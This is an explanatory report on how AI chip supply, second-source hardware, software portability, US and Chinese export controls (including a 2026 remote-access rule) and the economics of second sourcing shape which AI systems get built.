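# Scarce AI chips, second sources and export controls: how compute supply shapes which AI systems get built

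## Background: AI chips, how they are made and what a second source is

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Amazon designs Trainium and Huawei designs Ascend. Developers of large AI models use these chips in very large groups. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips.

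A developer that cannot get enough of one chip can wait, build a smaller model, rent chips, or use another make. Waiting delays its work, and a smaller model is usually less capable. Renting means running jobs on chips that somebody else owns, so the computing power a developer uses can differ from what it owns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, distinguishes the two in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the rented chips are in another country, the developer has remote access, meaning it uses them over a network without importing them.

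A second source is another supplier whose product a buyer can use for the same work if the first is scarce, expensive or cut off. Switching AI chips is difficult because a TPU or an Ascend can't directly replace an Nvidia GPU, and a buyer has to run a series of tests, known as qualification, before trusting a new chip with real jobs.

### The parts of an accelerator

An AI chip does its arithmetic on the logic die, a piece of silicon that cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres. The die's speed depends on how many arithmetic units it holds, how fast they run and whether data reach them in time. Epoch AI describes the rest of the package in a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip plans. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, whose thousands of short connections move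 data far faster than a circuit board could. The interposer can also join more than one logic die, which gets round the size limit on a single die. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, for example, combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

Big dies are expensive because they are more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working chips from the less mature process at SMIC, China's leading foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs).

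Few firms supply each part. The table below takes most of its chip designers from Epoch AI's notes on chip sales and its other suppliers mainly from the Huawei analysis. The cost shares are rounded from Epoch AI's estimates for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025.

| Part or step | Main firms | Firms in China | Share of component cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon | not included |
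| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | 63% |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian (chip packaging in general) | 15% |
| Other parts, such as power delivery | various | various | 10% |

The estimates are loose, and memory's share of the cost could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if all the component costs were at the extremes of their ranges. The ranking of components by cost is still fairly clear. Memory is also the part in shortest supply for Huawei.

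As the table shows, a buyer who moves some work from Nvidia to a second source such as AMD or Google no longer depends on one designer, but still depends on TSMC and the same three memory makers. Huawei also relied on some of these suppliers for its 910C, in which a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The last part of the hardware is the links between chips. Large models do not fit on one chip, so they are split across several that exchange data. The group of chips joined by a system's fastest links is called its scale-up domain. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 Blackwell GPUs can each send 900 gigabytes per second to the others at the same time. Traffic that leaves the rack drops to about 100 gigabytes per second per chip. Huawei's chips are weaker, but it connects more of them, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system at about 400 gigabytes per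 second each, and up to 8,192 in a system it scheduled for late 2026. The 8,192 figure is not comparable with Nvidia's 72, because data between distant chips in the larger Huawei system pass through several shared layers of the network. The advertised speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into that network, and the data may arrive at the other end more slowly.

### Training, prefill and decode

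Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The chips repeatedly run batches of text through the model, calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error, and apply the changes. A chip uses each weight it fetches from memory to process many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so its speed is usually limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. Training across many chips is also limited by communication between them. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, and at that scale their arithmetic units are increasingly idle until data arrives.

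Inference, the use of the finished model, has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference (2026)* therefore models prefill capacity from arithmetic speed and decode capacity from memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory supplies data.

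A model of 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 64 gigabytes. A single Nvidia H100 reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights takes about 19 milliseconds. Its 16-bit peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic for one token, at two operations per weight, takes less than 0.07 milliseconds at peak. A chip that decodes for one user therefore spends nearly all its time reading weights from memory, and faster arithmetic would gain almost nothing. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, however, the chip could read the weights once and do 4,096 times the arithmetic, which takes about 265 milliseconds and leaves the memory mostly idle.

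*HBM Is Not All You Need (2026)* supports this. It measured prefill on an A100, the Nvidia generation before the H100, using four models of 4 to 32 billion weights. With prompts of roughly 4,000 tokens, about 97% of the memory bandwidth went unused. With longer prompts, the models used more than 70% of the chip's peak arithmetic throughput. The paper concludes that cheaper graphics memory would be enough for prefill.

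The rule has exceptions. *SPAD (2025)*, a design study for separate prefill and decode chips, found that very short prompts, such as 64 tokens, make prefill more sensitive to memory bandwidth because each weight is used less. It also found that very long prompts push prefill back towards a memory limit. The A100 measurements show no such effect up to 16,000 tokens, so it may begin only at greater lengths or depend on the chip and the software. Decode becomes less sensitive to memory bandwidth when a chip serves many users together, because the chip reads the weights once for all of them. At a batch of 256, the study's decode chips fell behind its modelled H100s.

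Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same compute die but different memory. The 950PR, intended for prefill, has memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second and is probably not HBM. The 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI's interpretation is that Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most.

### Measures of computing power

Chip makers advertise peak speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second; a teraFLOPS is a trillion of them. No real job reaches the peak. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of it that goes into the model's own calculations:

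MFU = (operations the model needs per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip)

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token for a model that uses all its weights on every token. Suppose 1,024 H100s train such a model with 70 billion weights at 16-bit precision and process 960,000 tokens per second. The model's calculations then use about 403,000 of a possible 1,013,000 teraFLOPS, an MFU of about 40%. A slow chip with a high MFU can still do less work per second than a fast chip with a low MFU.

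US export law has its own measure, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the advertised speed. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result across them.

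For the H100, NVIDIA (2023) lists 3,958 teraFLOPS at 8 bits. That number assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a set pattern, and NVIDIA (2024), an edition of the datasheet with rounded figures, notes that the peaks halve without it. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity (the "dense" speed), which is 1,979 teraFLOPS:

TPP of the H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

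At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, but on numbers twice as long, so its total processing performance (TPP) is the same. That is more than three times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule controls a data-centre chip on TPP alone.

The H100-equivalent expresses any quantity of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI calculates it from dense 8-bit speed:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (dense 8-bit teraFLOPS of each chip ÷ 1,979)

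For the Ascend 910C, which has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents makes them easy to add up, but it leaves out memory bandwidth, links between chips and software. The 950PR and the 950DT have the same compute die, rated at about 1,000 teraFLOPS at 8 bits, so each counts as roughly half an H100. Yet the 950DT has about 1.2 times the H100's memory bandwidth, and the 950PR has about half of it. On paper, the 950DT can therefore do two and a half times as much decoding as the 950PR, though both have the same H100-equivalent count. Software also matters. In measurements that Epoch cites, the output per chip of one Nvidia rack differed almost fivefold between two serving programs.

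Epoch has since tried to fix this for inference with its Inference Performance Index of November 2026, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, world capacity for agentic inference (models working through many steps on a task) grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while computing power grew 2.6-fold on the older measure.

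### The software stack

Several layers of software sit between a model and a chip. Researchers write the top layer, the model code, in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and little of it is specific to any chip. A compiler, such as Google's XLA, turns this code into instructions for one kind of hardware, merging steps and sometimes changing the precision of the numbers. The heavy computation happens in kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on the chip's arithmetic units. Alongside the kernels, a communication library manages collective communication, in which many chips combine or share results during a job. Drivers at the bottom connect these layers to the hardware.

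Nvidia's version of the stack is CUDA, with libraries of ready-made kernels such as cuBLAS and a communication library called NCCL. Huawei's version is CANN. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, Amazon has a counterpart for nearly every layer: a connection to PyTorch, a kernel language called NKI, and libraries for mathematics and communication. The firm also reports that the AI developer Anthropic uses its own inference program and only custom NKI kernels on Amazon's chips. Getting good performance from those chips evidently took work well below the level of the model code.

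Much of that work does not carry over to another chip. A fast kernel cuts its matrices into blocks that fit one chip's internal memory and times each fetch so that the arithmetic units always have data to work on. On a chip with a different layout, the same blocks may be too large or too small, which slows the job down. Sometimes the code will not run at all. Huawei's earlier Ascend chips were programmed with instructions that each act on a whole row of numbers. Software for Nvidia GPUs is incompatible with that style because programmers write it for single threads, and the hardware runs many threads together. The Ascend 950 adds support for the Nvidia style, which takes some extra silicon.

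Wrong answers are worse than slow ones because they can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one case in unusual detail. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks among the likely ones. On TPUs, Anthropic's code calculated those probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes excluded from the choice.

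Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, believing that new code had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed another bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as turning debugging tools on or off, and Anthropic's standard evaluations did not detect the problem. Its engineers eventually stopped using the shortcut and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

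The case shows that a model that works on one chip needs to be checked separately on another. But a developer that used only TPUs could have hit the same bug, so the case isn't evidence that using chips from different makers is itself dangerous.

### Three ways to use several makes of chip

The simplest arrangement is a multi-vendor fleet, in which one developer owns or rents several makes of chip and runs each job on a single make. Anthropic serves its Claude models this way, on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Chips of different makes don't have to exchange data during a job. The drawback is that the developer must maintain several versions of the software and make sure that users get answers of the same quality from each. Anthropic writes that it must validate any infrastructure change on every platform. The bugs it had in 2025 produced different symptoms on different platforms at different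 rates, which made them harder to trace.

A single service can also run its stages on different chips, with prefill on one make and decode on another. This suits the hardware, for the reasons above, but for every request the prefill chip must send the KV cache in a layout and number format that the decode chip can use. For a model with 64 layers, each storing eight pairs of key and value vectors of 128 two-byte numbers per token, a prompt of 4,096 tokens produces a cache of about 1.1 gigabytes. A link of 100 gigabytes per second moves that in 11 milliseconds, which is tolerable, but a link a tenth as fast would add a delay that users might notice.

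The operator also has to decide how many chips of each make to buy and which stage each make will run. *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference (2026)* argues that putting the fastest hardware on the busiest stage is not enough, because each stage's share of the work changes with the lengths of prompts and answers. A split that suits long documents with short summaries may leave half the chips idle when users ask short questions and want long replies.

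Mixed-vendor training, in which one training run uses chips from different vendors, is the most demanding arrangement. In the usual method, groups of chips hold copies of the model, process different text and then combine their proposed changes to the weights before any group can take the next step. For a model of 32 billion weights at 16 bits, they must combine 64 gigabytes of changes at every step, whereas the inference service transfers its cache once per request. The vendors' communication libraries are designed for their own chips, so somebody has to build a link between them. If half the chips are twice as fast as the rest and all get equal shares of the work, the fast ones are idle for half of every step, and the cluster delivers at most two-thirds of its combined peak. Unequal shares can correct this, but the right shares depend on speed measured in the particular job rather than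 on peak figures. The chips may also round numbers differently. In a shared training run, such a discrepancy enters the weights and carries into every later step, whereas in a fleet it spoils some answers until engineers fix it.

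## What the export-control rules restrict

A developer's choice among these arrangements depends partly on the law and mostly on where its parent company is headquartered. An American firm can buy any accelerator on the market, but a Chinese firm can get most of the better ones only if the seller obtains a US licence. Since November 2026, a similar rule has covered large-scale renting abroad.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the US rules, which apply even to some chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law can cover a chip made in Taiwan with US technology, and in practice it covers nearly every advanced accelerator. Exports that require a licence can still go ahead if BIS grants one. It reviews applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. The strictest treatment applies to Macau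 and to Country Group D:5, a list of about twenty countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran.

### Chips, memory and foundries, 2022 to 2025

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance close to today's TPP and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, and later with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Chinese buyers could therefore still get the same arithmetic performance, though with slower communication between chips.

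In October 2023 BIS dropped the test on links, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a law-firm note. It kept the 4,800 TPP threshold and added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have matched the power of one restricted chip by combining many small unrestricted ones. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the limits for 3A090, the US control list's entry for advanced chips.

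| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 500 square millimetres has a density of 8 and falls into the stricter category. Spreading the same computing power over 800 square millimetres lowers the density to 5, which only moves the chip to the less strict category, 3A090.b. To fall outside both categories, the chip would need more than 2,500 square millimetres, about the area of three of the largest dies a factory can make.

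The 2023 rule also required licences for exports to about 45 destinations, and to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

These limits applied to finished processors, so Chinese designers could still buy foreign HBM for their own processors. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to HBM in December 2024 by adding it to the control list as 3A090.c. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers roughly 800 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, more than three times the limit. Because the foreign direct product rule also applies to HBM, the control covers SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea as well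 as Micron in the United States.

Another route was to design a chip in China and have a foreign foundry make it, ordering through an intermediary if necessary. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued in January of that year, requires the foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the designer has "approved" or "authorised" status, or unless a trusted foundry or packaging firm attests to features of the finished chip, such as having fewer than 30 billion transistors.

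In the same week, BIS published a far broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, to stop China from obtaining computing power through third countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that 18 partners such as Japan and the United Kingdom could have received chips under an exemption, while many other countries faced national caps. Small buyers could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS never enforced the rule, having announced that month that it would not.

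BIS replaced the rule with guidance, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export law, because the chips may embody US technology used without a licence. A developer outside China that uses Ascend as an alternative to Nvidia therefore takes on a legal risk as well as the engineering work.

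### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its performance density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. But TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 4 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.35. It could therefore decode slightly faster than the H100 for a single user, despite having only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic throughput.

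In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made these changes through communications with Nvidia and licensing decisions, and did not publish a new threshold that other chip designers could work to.

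BIS then made a larger concession in a published rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. The rule moved some chips for buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800, is within both limits. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919 and 6,000, is only just within them. Nvidia's B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

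Exports may not delay any US customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips meant for US users. The computing power shipped to China and Macau in a given product may be no more than half of what US customers have received in that product since its launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China. This cap stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips. It would be zero for a chip that qualifies for this review but that the maker sells only in China.

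An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from every shipment before export. The exporter must also show that no military or weapons programme will use the chips, including over a network, and must list any intended remote users from China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out the chips, its customers need BIS's permission to pass models trained on them to users the exporter has not disclosed.

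The concession covers only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies elsewhere. An exporter could therefore get a licence to deliver H200s to a company in Shanghai but expect a refusal for the same company's data centre in Kuala Lumpur.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips in Kuala Lumpur. BIS had long advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In its 2025 guidance, BIS called some of this business a warning sign, particularly training models for Chinese companies, but set no clear limit.

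BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send covered chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. This interim final rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this control does not cover separate HBM.

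Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can thus give Chinese customers access to at most 757 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) applies the same calculation to other chips, using approximate TPP figures.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
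| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The control applies to any chip that meets the 3A090 limits and falls under US law, whoever makes it. Google advertises 4,614 teraFLOPS at 8 bits for its Ironwood TPU, which gives a TPP of about 36,900, so 326 of them would exceed the threshold. Chips from different makers are counted together. A customer with 400 H100s and 300 MI325Xs has access to about 12.6 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold, although neither group would alone. A second source helps a Chinese tenant abroad only if its chips are outside US jurisdiction or below the 3A090 limits.

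A developer with 757 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days at an MFU of 40%. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens. This is a lot of computing power, but xAI's Colossus had more than 250 times as many chips in March 2025.

BIS counts the access that covered companies receive, not the size of the data centre, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A site with 50,000 H100s may therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese firm. BIS refers to covered companies in the plural, which suggests that they all share one allowance. If so, ten Chinese tenants with 80 H100s each would together exceed it.

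An operator also cannot get around the rules by spreading the work over several sites, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that a network joins into a single pool. The link may be purely digital. Cloud companies commonly balance jobs between linked sites, so some may have to separate the chips they offer to Chinese customers from the rest.

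### Who has to know, and who needs the licence

These restrictions depend on the supplier's "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This prevents the seller and the data centre from avoiding the restrictions by not asking about customers.

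Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the licence requirement also covers a data centre whose customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by having a Singaporean firm rent the chips and run the training job.

The duty also continues after delivery. If a data centre begins to provide more than the threshold to Chinese customers, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence even if another company imported the chips. WilmerHale points out that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

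Services that exceeded the threshold before publication have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, and operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule is loosely drafted. It applies to a "significant" volume of computing power, but BIS does not define the word. A&O Shearman, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), considers it reasonable to read this as more than 12 million TPP. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

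The rules make an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and social media. The exception applies only if the system does nothing else, and it excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s to rank its products, but would lose the exception if it used the same chips to write product descriptions. The supplier must report any such arrangement to BIS.

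Since 2023 the rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now also asserts that this requirement always covered data centres abroad where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power, and it advises companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls this account of the earlier law contestable. BIS's own advice on cloud services supports that criticism, as does its need for a new rule. If BIS is right, a Chinese company that rents all of a small foreign site could fall under the older control even with far fewer than 758 H100s.

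Chinese companies can still rent chips in data centres in the United States, because the new control does not apply to chips that have not left the country. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, predicts that BIS will clarify the point.

### Five more countries and a stricter test for foundries

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS thinks chips delivered there are too likely to end up in China. Recipients headquartered in the US or with a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received the chips, how many, and at what TPP. According to a separate note in the National Law Review (2026), BIS will judge other applications partly on how well the country in question enforces its own export controls.

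An American cloud company in Malaysia can thus receive chips without this licence, but it still needs one under the data-centre control if it rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. For the rest of the world, the rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, although exports to the United Arab Emirates remain subject to a separate licence requirement, with a presumption of approval and an exception for certain preapproved companies.

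BIS removed two of the ways foundries could overcome the January 2025 presumption. An attestation about the finished chip no longer suffices if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or one of the five added countries. The designer must have approved or authorised status. A foundry or packaging firm also now needs a licence to transfer a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the designer has neither status.

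These rules could reduce the number of second sources outside China. Holland & Knight note that only chip designers from Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries can be "authorised". Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli start-up without approval faces immediate disruption. BIS (2026) moved the deadline for approval applications to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

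### Legal authority, enforcement and pending legislation

BIS may not have the power to do all this. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology, and a data centre that rents out computing power transfers none of these to its customer. WilmerHale observe that BIS itself had argued for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. The bill had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it is enacted first. BIS's authority is clearer for the part of the rule that governs shipments of chips to data centres, since those are exports in the ordinary sense.

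Enforcement is also uncertain. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which agencies rarely say about their own regulations. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, will enforce it. The rule also gives BIS wide discretion, since licence review under the data-centre control is case by case with no stated factors.

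Nvidia had already acted on its own. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. If the quota refers to computing power, a partner that meets it would also pass BIS's 50% test. The partner could still be far over the new threshold, because the remaining 49% of a site with 10,000 H100s is 4,900 chips.

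### China's own restrictions

China may still keep out a chip that the US has licensed for export. Chinese authorities have discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips since 2025, mostly without publishing rules. In an official notice on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, but the notice did not ban the chip.

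The stricter measures are known from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. In January 2026 it reported that customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted to enter, and later that month it reported that China had approved a first batch. These reports suggest that officials decide on H200 imports purchase by purchase, while state-funded data centres face a general ban on foreign chips.

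Chips below the US limits face the same obstacle. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a desktop GPU unveiled in September 2026, complies with the US rules and needs no rented data centre. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* relays a December report by The Information that ByteDance and others had linked many of these chips and found they could pretrain small models on them. That report also relied on unnamed sources. The US thresholds apply to each chip, so they do not limit how many a company inside China may connect. But Beijing may not allow bulk purchases, and Nvidia has paused work on a rack for 256 of the chips while it waits for guidance from both governments.

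## Economic theory and history: when a second source is worth its cost

A developer that could lose its chip supply through a U.S. or Chinese government decision has reason to prepare a second supplier. But it pays for the preparation even if that decision never comes, and the second supplier's chips may be worse or more expensive. Economists studied this trade-off in the 1980s, when chip buyers often insisted on two suppliers. The Supreme Court of California noted in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (1994) that computer makers wanted competition and a reliable supply. The theory from that period also explains why a monopolist might choose to create its own competitor.

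### Why a monopolist may want a competitor

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) models a monopolist selling a new product that customers must spend money to adopt, for instance by rewriting software. Once a customer has paid this setup cost, the monopolist can raise the price, and it cannot guarantee that it won't. Customers who expect this may not buy. In the model, if setup costs are large, the monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to face competition later. If they are small, it can typically earn just as much without the commitment.

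A simplified example shows why the size of the setup cost matters. Suppose the product is worth $60 to a customer in each of two years and costs $20 a year to make. By the second year the customer has already paid for setup, so the monopolist charges the full $60. The customer will buy only if a low first-year price makes up for the setup cost. If setup costs $30, a first-year price of $30 is low enough. The monopolist then earns $10 in the first year and $40 in the second. That is the whole gain available from the sale, so a commitment could not raise its profit.

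If setup costs $70, the monopolist would have to pay customers $10 to take the product in the first year, and some people would take the money and never use the product. Suppose instead it licenses a competitor to start selling in the second year, for a royalty of $25 a unit. Competition then holds the second-year price to $45, the competitor's production cost plus the royalty. The customer expects to gain $15 that year, so will pay $5 in the first. The monopolist loses $15 in the first year and makes $25 in the second, whichever firm supplies the unit. Its total profit is $10, on a sale it would otherwise have lost.

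Chip manufacturing provides some evidence of this kind of lock-in. Economists writing for the Federal Reserve Board compared chip prices in Taiwan and China, where producers start using each generation of technology at least two years later than in Taiwan. If Taiwanese producers charged more only because their chips were better, the price gap should have stayed constant. It narrowed over time, as one would expect if early customers were locked in and Taiwanese firms had to compete harder for new ones as those customers left.

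Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, assumes instead that a contract can fix the price but not the quality, which could include prompt delivery or quick repair of faults. Customers have little reason to believe a sole supplier's promise of good quality, but they can believe two suppliers that must compete on it. Licensing a competitor can therefore raise demand for the product, perhaps by enough to pay for higher production costs. If one firm sells a million chips for $50 each and makes them for $30 each, it earns $20 million. If licensing raises the production cost to $34 but customers then buy 1.5 million chips at the same price, the two firms earn $24 million between them, and a suitable royalty leaves the licensor better off. Shepard based some of the model's features on the semiconductor industry.

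AI developers resemble the customers in both models. They spend heavily on software for a particular chip, and they depend on things that are hard to specify in a contract, such as how quickly the supplier fixes a compiler. In both models, however, the seller has a reason to invite competition only if it wants more demand. A chip maker that already sells everything it can get manufactured gains little from attracting more customers, so the buyers have to create the second source themselves.

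### Learning by doing

A buyer that does so has another problem because the original supplier has had more practice. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models this for military purchases. A firm develops a new weapon and makes the initial batch under a government contract. The government then auctions the remaining production, with a second source bidding against the developer. Costs fall with experience, the developer knows its own costs better than the government, and the government could buy a more expensive alternative system instead.

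Suppose each doubling of a firm's total output cuts its unit cost by 20%. A developer that has made 800 units then has about half the unit cost of a second source that has made 100. The second source can still limit what the developer charges, but its costs may be too high to force the price down to the developer's cost. Splitting production evenly from the start avoids this gap, but each firm learns more slowly. If two firms make 500 units each instead of one firm making 1,000, the last units cost 25% more.

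The developer may also exaggerate its costs to get a better contract. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* identifies the contracts that minimise the government's costs while giving the developer a reason to reveal its own. Under these contracts, production of the new system stops if the developer's costs turn out to be high. The threat to stop production is credible partly because the government can buy something else instead.

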